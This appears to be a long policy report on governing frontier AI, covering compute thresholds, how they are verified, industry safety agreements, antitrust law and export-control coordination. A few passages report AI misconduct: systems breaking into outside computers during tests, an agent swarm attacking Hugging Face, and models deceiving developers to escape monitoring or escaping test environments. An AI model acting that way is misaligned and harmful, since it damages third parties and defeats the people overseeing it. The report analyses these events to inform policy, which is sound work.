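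New York largely copied California's law but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York also created an office to write detailed rules. Amendments cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The EU threatens by far the largest fines, up to €600 million for a lab with €20 billion in turnover.

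### What governments learn and what they can check

Of the three laws, only the EU's clearly requires labs to report the compute figure itself to a government. The lab gives the figure to two significant figures and explains how it estimated it. California's law uses training compute to decide who must report, but does not list it among the items required in the public report on a new model. That report covers the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large labs add summaries of their risk assessments.

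California's incident reports will also miss some important events. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a leading model's weights without hurting anyone, no report would be required under that clause. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. The public may hear little about the incidents that are reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the state can share them with the federal government.

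Cloud providers could check part of what a lab reports. Suppose a lab declares a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold, and its cloud provider has billed it for 25 million H100-hours. At 40 percent of full speed, those chips could have performed about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the threshold. But the lab may have spent most of those hours on experiments, which the Commission's rules largely exclude. The provider can therefore use billing records to show that a lab rented too little compute to pass the threshold, but not to prove that the lab passed it.

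Software can use a provider's power and network data to distinguish training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that did this with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Regulators also can't use them to determine which training runs contributed to the final model.

Chip makers know less than cloud providers about how people use the chips. They can confirm how many chips they shipped, which gives an upper bound on how much training the owner could have done. The H100 also has internal counters that track its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for monitoring an owner who wants to cheat. Google is especially hard to monitor because it designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers, so no outside supplier has comparable records.

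The best check on a false figure may be the lab's own employees, who know which experiments fed into a model. California forbids labs from punishing employees who report a violation of the law to the attorney general. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool.

### Whether compute still identifies the right models

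Belfield gives the main argument for compute thresholds, which is that developers know before training how much compute a model will use. A rule based directly on dangerous abilities would be better targeted, but developers often discover those abilities only after training or even after release. A high threshold also spares small developers, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one for now.

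A fixed threshold soon covers more models than intended. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, a leading model that OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If training compute for the most advanced systems doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

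Better algorithms cause the opposite problem by letting capable models stay below the threshold. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed. V3 did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on most public tests with perhaps a fifth of the compute. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models, but it would also exclude larger models like V3.

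Distillation widens this gap, since the compute spent on the parent model does not count. Using more compute at inference widens it too. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model can make up for less training by producing many answers and choosing among them, or by reasoning for longer. In a hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per answer. Each answer then needs more compute, so someone who stole such a model would need many chips to use it on a large scale.

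California's compute threshold explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The EU's includes any compute that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning is therefore less of a legal problem than critics sometimes suggest. Its growth mainly makes the 6 × *P* × *D* shortcut less accurate, because the model generates much of its own training material. It also makes outside checks harder. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this kind of training is easier to spread over several sites because the chips exchange fewer updates.

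### Updating the threshold or replacing it

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. According to Ansari, one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but in April Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to an update. A fixed schedule would be more predictable, although regular increases can quickly make a threshold meaningless, as they did with the supercomputer controls.

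Researchers also disagree about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. This thousandfold difference, even among people who want a limit, suggests that the evidence linking compute to danger is too weak to settle on a number.

Capability tests could catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that early in 2026 the Commission gave low priority to rules on the criteria for these designations. Using both measures makes more sense than choosing one, because regulators can use compute to decide which training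 runs to watch before they finish, then use capability tests to identify which models need strict safeguards.

California's $500 million revenue test spares smaller companies the cost of the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a leading model without having to publish a risk plan.

A law could instead regulate the company, for example any lab that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. It would cover experiments, internal use and security across all the lab's models, and the regulator would not have to decide which operations belong to which model. Auditors already check spending, which is easier to verify than FLOP. But large companies such as Google would have to separate AI research from their other costs, and the law would still not cover a small lab that cheaply distilled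 a dangerous model. California's law partly takes this approach. It uses one model's training compute to identify a lab, but the lab's plan for managing risks must cover the company's security, governance and internal use of AI.

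## Agreements among companies and the limits of antitrust law

The laws on compute thresholds bind each AI lab separately. If one lab is more careful than the laws require, its competitors may not do the same, so the labs have also made joint promises. Antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) limits how far these promises can go, because it normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce or sell less.

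### Three joint commitments

| | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | July 2023 | May 2024 | September 29, 2026 |
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | 16 at first, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung, the UAE's G42 and China's Zhipu. Nvidia joined later | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia |
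| **Main promise** | Share safety research and information about threats | Publish a safety plan and hold back models that are too risky | Set up internal controls and outside audits |
| **Limits on compute** | None | None | None |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The three largest cloud providers belong to it, but its work concerns models, and neither Nvidia nor AMD was among its first six members.

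The Seoul commitments come closest to a promise to slow down. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would not tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, and nobody can penalize one that sets it too high or ignores it. Because the companies set their levels separately, none has agreed with a competitor about when to stop, so the commitments are fairly safe under antitrust law.

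The Biden administration had already obtained similar voluntary commitments from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined a year later, according to The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the voluntary framework in an order Trump signed in 2026 as a continuation of that approach, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security.

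### The Accord's four layers

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a run of incidents in which AI systems had broken into outside computers during tests. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
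2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, which reports to the company's board. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but a regulator backs it.

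The Accord may still have some indirect legal effect. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case against a company that advertised audits it didn't carry out. California already requires large labs to follow the risk plans they publish, so those plans have more legal force than a lab's signature on the Accord.

The text does not deal with compute. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes all four layers, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the opening and closing passages. None of these passages mentions compute, chips, data centers or the size of a training run. The commitments apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Nvidia develops some of its own models, so its signature covers those models but not its chip sales.

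AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and Microsoft's, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did not sign either. AMD's missing signature makes little difference because the accord contains no commitments for chip sellers. Microsoft's matters more because the company trains its own models and owns many of the chips that OpenAI uses.

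The signatories disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, whereas Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026). Both readings fit the Accord's text, which says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time.

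### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A lab that slows down alone is in the same position as a chip maker that adopts alone in the game with two chip makers.

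Amodei published a more detailed plan on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also cites the incident in July when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

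1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argues that current models show these problems, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

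Only the second step could involve compute. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that Amodei suggested labs could limit their training compute, the structure of their training runs, and their use of AI to improve AI. A limit on training compute alone might hardly reduce demand for chips, since final training runs use a small share of a lab's compute. A limit on AI-run research would affect chip makers more, because experiments use a much larger share.

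Neither proposal relies mainly on compute suppliers. The employees addressed their request to the government, and Amodei's evaluators would verify the limits from inside the labs. Cloud providers could help with verification by supplying their billing records. Chip makers would mostly have to accept existing limits on their sales. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) describes Amodei's third step as seeking cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls".

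Other executives supported the September essay within hours but backed different measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's version would require nothing of compute suppliers and would let a lab keep using its best models to build better ones, the process that worries Amodei most.

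Because Trump rejected a slowdown, Amodei's November essay puts more weight on Congress. He proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Legislation would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a limit that Congress imposes is not an agreement among competitors. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

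### Why a joint slowdown can be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. US courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly cut output for its own sake. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Holland & Knight considers the choice between these two tests decisive, because a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court treats as a plain cut in output.

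The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition, and that competitors could not justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A lab that defends an agreed slowdown on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making almost the same argument.

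The labs' best antitrust defense is probably that safety makes AI a better product. Customers may buy more from companies whose models they trust, and a court can weigh that as a benefit to competition. This argument supports a shared testing standard better than a cap on training, because a cap keeps better products from customers whether or not they trust the existing ones. Courts have also not decided a case in which the feared harm was a catastrophe for people who never bought the product.

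On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept that each company may slow down on its own but argue that the companies cannot lawfully agree to do so. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

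Those statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement to cut output. Praising a competitor's essay is not a promise to train less, and Altman's specific promise was to admit evaluators. But Amodei had invited his rivals to coordinate on pace, and courts can infer an agreement from an invitation followed by matching conduct. If several labs slowed at the same time, the plaintiffs would have a stronger case, even if each lab had its own reasons.

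Chip makers face a related rule against group boycotts, which could bar Nvidia and AMD from agreeing to sell no chips to labs that refuse an outside audit. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement among dress designers, who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The designers said they were protecting themselves from piracy, but the Court would not let them act as a private government for their industry. Nvidia and AMD could each adopt an audit condition independently. Nvidia did something similar in November 2026, when it required some cloud providers to use its tracking software. But a dominant company has less freedom to refuse customers, especially in Europe.

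EU law explicitly covers agreements that slow innovation. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. Among other things, the three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The Commission accepted that they had not fixed prices but still called the arrangement a cartel.

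Unlike the carmakers, which held back a technology that protected the public, labs in a pacing agreement would hold back one that the agreement's supporters consider dangerous. This difference could help the labs, because Article 101 allows an exemption for agreements that improve products or advance technical progress. The labs would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. Indispensability would be the hardest to prove if each lab could make its own models safe by delaying them alone. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, even if the US government had permitted the agreement.

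### What rivals can agree on and tell each other

Companies have much more freedom to set safety standards than to limit output. They can usually agree on how to test a model for dangerous knowledge, what an incident report should contain, or how a chip should sign a location check. The legal risk is lower if any company can take part, the standard is based on technical evidence, and each company decides whether to follow it. In the diesel case, the Commission raised no objection to a common design for the tank's filler opening.

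Whether antitrust law allows competitors to exchange information depends on what they share and how. A lab can tell its competitors how an agent escaped from a test environment, so they can close the same gap. It should not tell them when it will release its next model, how many chips it has ordered or what it will charge. A warning that a planned model has a dangerous ability falls between the two, because it also shows how advanced the model is. An outside evaluator could collect such warnings and pass on only what other labs need to protect themselves.

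The executives' dispute over a legal waiver partly reflects this distinction. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the talks or waive antitrust restrictions. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the labs could cooperate on safety without a waiver. It also reports talks on an industry standards body. Both men can be right, because a joint limit on progress goes beyond the ordinary cooperation of a standards body.

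US companies have little official guidance on which agreements between competitors are legal. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on new ones early in 2026 but had not issued any by that summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that genuine joint ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and it can spare companies that register them from triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

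The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a small group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue over a plan that a company has described to it. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another replied that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may bar judges from accepting safety as a justification for reducing competition.

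A business review letter would help with a standards body, but private plaintiffs could still sue over a plan the Justice Department had approved and recover three times their losses. A waiver that bound only the agencies would not stop those suits either.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used to make labs report large training runs, offers stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies, as follows:

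1. The president, or an official to whom he has delegated the power, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense or preparations for it.
2. The official consults the attorney general and the chair of the FTC, then invites companies to help draft the agreement.
3. Government officials run the meetings and keep full records.
4. The attorney general must find that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition.
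5. The agreement expires after at most five years unless the government renews it.

A company later sued under federal or state antitrust law can use the agreement as a defense, but it has to prove that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. The defense fails if the company acted in order to break antitrust law. Unlike a business review letter, the defense works against private plaintiffs as well as the government.

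Section 708 is in force and, unlike most of the act, does not lapse if Congress fails to renew it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, and the Energy Department used it in 2025 to bring companies together on nuclear fuel.

An agreement on AI could include chip makers and cloud providers as well as labs. They might agree, for example, to report suspicious orders to one government office, or to stop supplying a customer that evades safety tests. Section 708 fits these uses better than it fits a general slowdown, because the attorney general could more easily find that nothing less would work. It also requires far more of the government than Amodei had asked for, since officials would have to run the labs' discussions, and he wrote that they need not take part.

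The main obstacle is political. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, so his administration is unlikely to find that unchecked progress threatens national defense. It might accept a narrower agreement on cyberattacks or diverted chips, since it already treats both as security problems.

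### Whether pacts protect the leading companies

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to set. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios expected similar accusations in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Chinese newspapers have also criticized Amodei's plan. The Global Times described it as an attempt to create "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China Daily compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

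The effect on newcomers depends on the kind of limit. Suppose a leading lab trains with 4 units of compute and a newcomer with 1. If a pact lets every lab double its compute each year, after two years the leader has 16 units and the newcomer 4, so the leader is still four times as large. If the pact caps every lab at 4 units, a newcomer that doubles each year catches up in two years. A limit on the rate of progress therefore tends to protect the leader, while a fixed cap restricts it first. Amodei's phrase "limits on the rate" is closer to the first kind, which suits Anthropic, although a rule that applied only above a high threshold would give newcomers room to catch up.

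Audits favor large companies because a start-up may need the same kind of evaluation as Google but has less revenue to pay for it. AI Central adds that a company that helps to set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model may pass. Companies in other industries have used this kind of influence against competitors. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used building code. The steel conduit makers said plastic was a fire hazard. A jury found that they had restrained trade, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat their conduct as protected lobbying.

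The charge is weakest against Amodei's first step. Anthropic accepted the burden of embedded evaluators before its rivals had to, and any lab can do the same without permission. The Accord also gives its signatories no control over anyone else's models or chips. The charge is much stronger against a private limit on training compute, and strongest against an agreement among suppliers to decide who can buy chips, particularly because Nvidia owns stakes in some of its customers. Whether or not Amodei is sincere, governments could reduce the problem by setting the limit themselves, exempting small developers, and giving companies that did not write a standard a vote on changes to it.

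### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order had to solve a similar problem. A customer sends a genetic sequence online and receives the DNA by mail, so someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. A seller can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks cost money and delay orders, so a careful seller may lose business to a careless one.

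Five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol in November 2009. The members check both sequences and customers, and keep records for eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The protocol sets minimum safety checks and lets each company decide its own prices, output and new products, so it is very different from the agreements that antitrust law treats most harshly.

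The US government followed in October 2010 with voluntary screening guidance for orders of double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long, and broadened it in 2023 to include shorter sequences. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. Sellers could still decline to screen, but they would lose those customers.

Screening coverage remained uneven. The MIT researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt tested it with the FBI's knowledge by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them. The 36 may still have screened their orders, because the test measured how easily a skilled buyer can evade screening. It shows that a seller can follow a protocol and still miss the orders that matter most. A buyer can also try to avoid screening by finding a supplier outside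 the consortium or buying a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory.

The purchasing rule did not last. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, more than 16 years after the industry protocol, no US federal statute or general EU law required all sellers to screen their orders, and screening in the United States still depended mainly on voluntary practice. The European Commission had proposed EU rules in December 2025, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a US bill to make screening mandatory.

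A protocol for AI chips could reach high coverage with fewer participants than one for synthetic DNA, because dozens of companies sell synthetic DNA, while a handful design most AI chips and TSMC makes most of them. But a court would look harder at an agreement among so few companies, because customers whom they all refused would have almost nowhere else to go. The safest design to copy from the DNA companies is for chip makers to use a common check on orders but each decide separately whether to sell.

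## Aligning the countries that hold the supply chain

A government can impose limits that companies may not lawfully agree on, but sellers in other countries can undo those limits. Suppose, with invented shares, that American companies make 40 percent of the chipmaking tools China buys, and Dutch and Japanese companies make the rest. If Washington bans American sales and foreign companies replace three quarters of them, China gets only 10 percent fewer tools, while American toolmakers lose all their Chinese sales. If all three countries impose the ban, toolmakers lose two and a half times the sales that the American companies lost alone, but China loses ten times as many tools.

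Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so the Dutch government can keep them from China without another supplier's help. But many other tools have a second supplier in an allied country. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the complaint behind the latest US bill: China can buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers, which puts American producers at a disadvantage.

The US government can persuade the governments of other supplier countries to adopt the same rule, or it can extend its own law to those countries' companies. It has done both since the start of the Cold War.

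### CoCom's lists and veto

The United States and its allies created CoCom in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other Communist countries. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. No treaty bound them, and *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) calls CoCom a "gentlemen's agreement" that each member carried out under its own laws.

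CoCom kept three secret control lists, for nuclear items, weapons and dual-use goods. Secrecy hid sensitive information from the Soviet Union and protected member governments from political opposition at home. The secrecy was never complete, because members' own published control lists often reflected the secret ones.

CoCom's members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict. They also reviewed proposed exceptions for sales of listed goods, so one government could object to another's export before it happened. But a government that ignored an objection broke no law, and CoCom could not penalize it. CoCom had about a dozen permanent staff and an annual budget of roughly $500,000.

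The United States also backed this voluntary agreement with some compulsion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it denied aid to countries that allowed strategic exports to the Communist bloc. That was a serious threat to European governments that still depended on American money, but it must have weakened as their economies recovered.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s, a Soviet trade organization with links to the KGB bought machines for shaping submarine propellers. Smoother propellers are quieter, which makes a submarine harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold four large milling machines for $17.4 million and then four smaller ones for $10.7 million. Norway's state-owned Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik supplied computers and software to control them.

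CoCom's rules banned the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. The first four machines that Toshiba Machine sold to the Soviet Union could move along nine. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines had only two axes, and Kongsberg, which supplied the computers that controlled them, told Norwegian officials that the computers were for a less capable model. Both governments approved the exports. CoCom's rule was strict enough, but its enforcement depended on officials who trusted the exporters' descriptions.

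Accounts differ on how the sale came to light. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company that arranged it tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. A routine inspection did not uncover the sale in either account.

Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, which cost the company over $100 million in sales. It had earned about $28 million from the machines. If its managers had foreseen the ban and cared only about sales, a 28 percent chance of detection would have deterred them. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

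Estimates of the damage to the US Navy vary too widely to be much use, from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Soviet Union had also begun building quieter submarines before the machines arrived.

The case changed enforcement more than it changed CoCom's rules. A US government document released by the CIA states that Japan and Norway recognized that their penalties had been too weak and strengthened them. About three years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Japan was enforcing its controls far more rigorously than ever before. In 1988, Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred federal agencies from buying most products of the parent companies. The United States thus punished foreign companies for selling foreign goods to a third country, even though their own governments had already acted.

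CoCom's members disbanded it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and they no longer agreed on whom to restrict.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia. Its members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which they can change only by consensus. They have no agreed target country. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and other members can't veto it.

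Both features make Wassenaar a poor tool for controlling chips. A member can accept that a chipmaking tool belongs on the list and still license its sale to China. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most major chip suppliers have been trying to cut off its access to chips, but Russia can block any addition to the list, and Western officials say it has blocked many. Taiwan is also not a member.

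Some members have worked around the veto by writing the same controls into national law. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, France, Britain and Canada each adopted controls on quantum computers and some advanced chip technologies, with very similar technical limits. The United States followed in September 2024 and waived the license requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. Countries that adopted the controls therefore got easier trade with the others, and Russia could not block them.

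These controls need no new organization, but each government must have the legal power to restrict goods that are not on an international list. Exporters also have to check every national list, and small differences between the lists can create gaps, because a buyer needs to find only one country that left an item out.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States compels compliance abroad mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control goods that never enter the country. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule covers certain foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. The rule applies only to particular combinations of products, destinations, buyers and uses.

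Suppose a foundry in Taiwan uses American machines to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer. The foundry needs a US license from BIS if the rule covers that type of chip, the foundry made it with the specified American technology, and the destination or customer is restricted. This applies even if the designer, factory and buyer are all foreign. If the foundry ships without a license, it risks fines and losing American parts, software and repairs.

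BIS used this power against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. In October 2022 BIS added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers going to China. In December 2024 it extended the approach to chipmaking equipment, including foreign machines whose essential components, such as chips, could not be made without American technology. Nearly all machines fit that description, because modern ones contain many chips and most foundries use some American tools.

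BIS could claim authority over Dutch and Japanese equipment, but it exempted that equipment and let the two governments run their own controls. It also exempted equipment from about 30 other countries, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The US rules of October 2022 stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's most advanced chip factories and restricted the help American citizens could give those factories. Washington then asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own companies' tools. It particularly wanted to stop ASML from selling China its better immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and a layer of water to print fine patterns. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China since 2019.

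The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment on July 23, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced immersion machines on September 1. Neither rule named China, which let both governments present the controls as ordinary national policy and probably made retaliation less likely.

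Both companies stood to lose a lot of sales. China accounted for 29 percent of ASML's system sales in 2023, and for more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2024. But the controls did not end the trade. Chinese factories bought many older machines that the rules still allowed, and ordered restricted ones before the deadline. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third. Stockpiling was only part of the reason, as ASML attributed much of the increase to old orders that it could fill because other customers had delayed theirs.

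The Netherlands later closed some of the gaps. In September 2024 it took over licensing of two older immersion lithography models that the United States had restricted a year earlier, and in 2025 it extended its licensing rules to some measuring and inspection equipment.

Servicing remained the largest gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to service tools in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. A ban on new machines has little effect on a factory that already owns enough of them, but its lithography machines still need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. After China's purchases in 2023 and 2024, restricting servicing may give governments more influence over its current production than further limits on new sales would.

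### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main attempt to reach agreement is Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, including minerals, energy, chip factories, data centers and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, Australia and the UAE attended the first meeting, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). Germany, Greece and the EU joined in June 2026.

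The non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by September, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Taiwan has endorsed it without signing. The signatories now include the governments of nearly every important supplier of chips, memory and chipmaking tools outside China, so the group is well suited to joint export controls.

Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, said in June that governments should focus on the opportunities of AI instead of mainly restricting it (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Members get investment, contacts and easier trade. The UAE expects faster US reviews of its investments, and a planned scheme called Pax Pass would speed up trusted shipments through Panama.

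Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces a second declaration, which the United States and nine other members signed in San Francisco on November 15. They reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, and planned working groups on supply chains and security, among other subjects. Cooperation on enforcement would have helped in the Toshiba case. But under this wording each country keeps its own policy, so a member can honor the declaration and still let its companies service Chinese factories. Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and the other EU members did not.

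Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) reports that Helberg called the group a "coalition of capabilities" whose membership depends on each country's industries and companies. There is also a consortium of investors. In June, 35 parties signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity. The National describes all 35 as countries, but ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) says they included industry representatives. None of these texts requires a company to refuse a sale.

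### The Match Act

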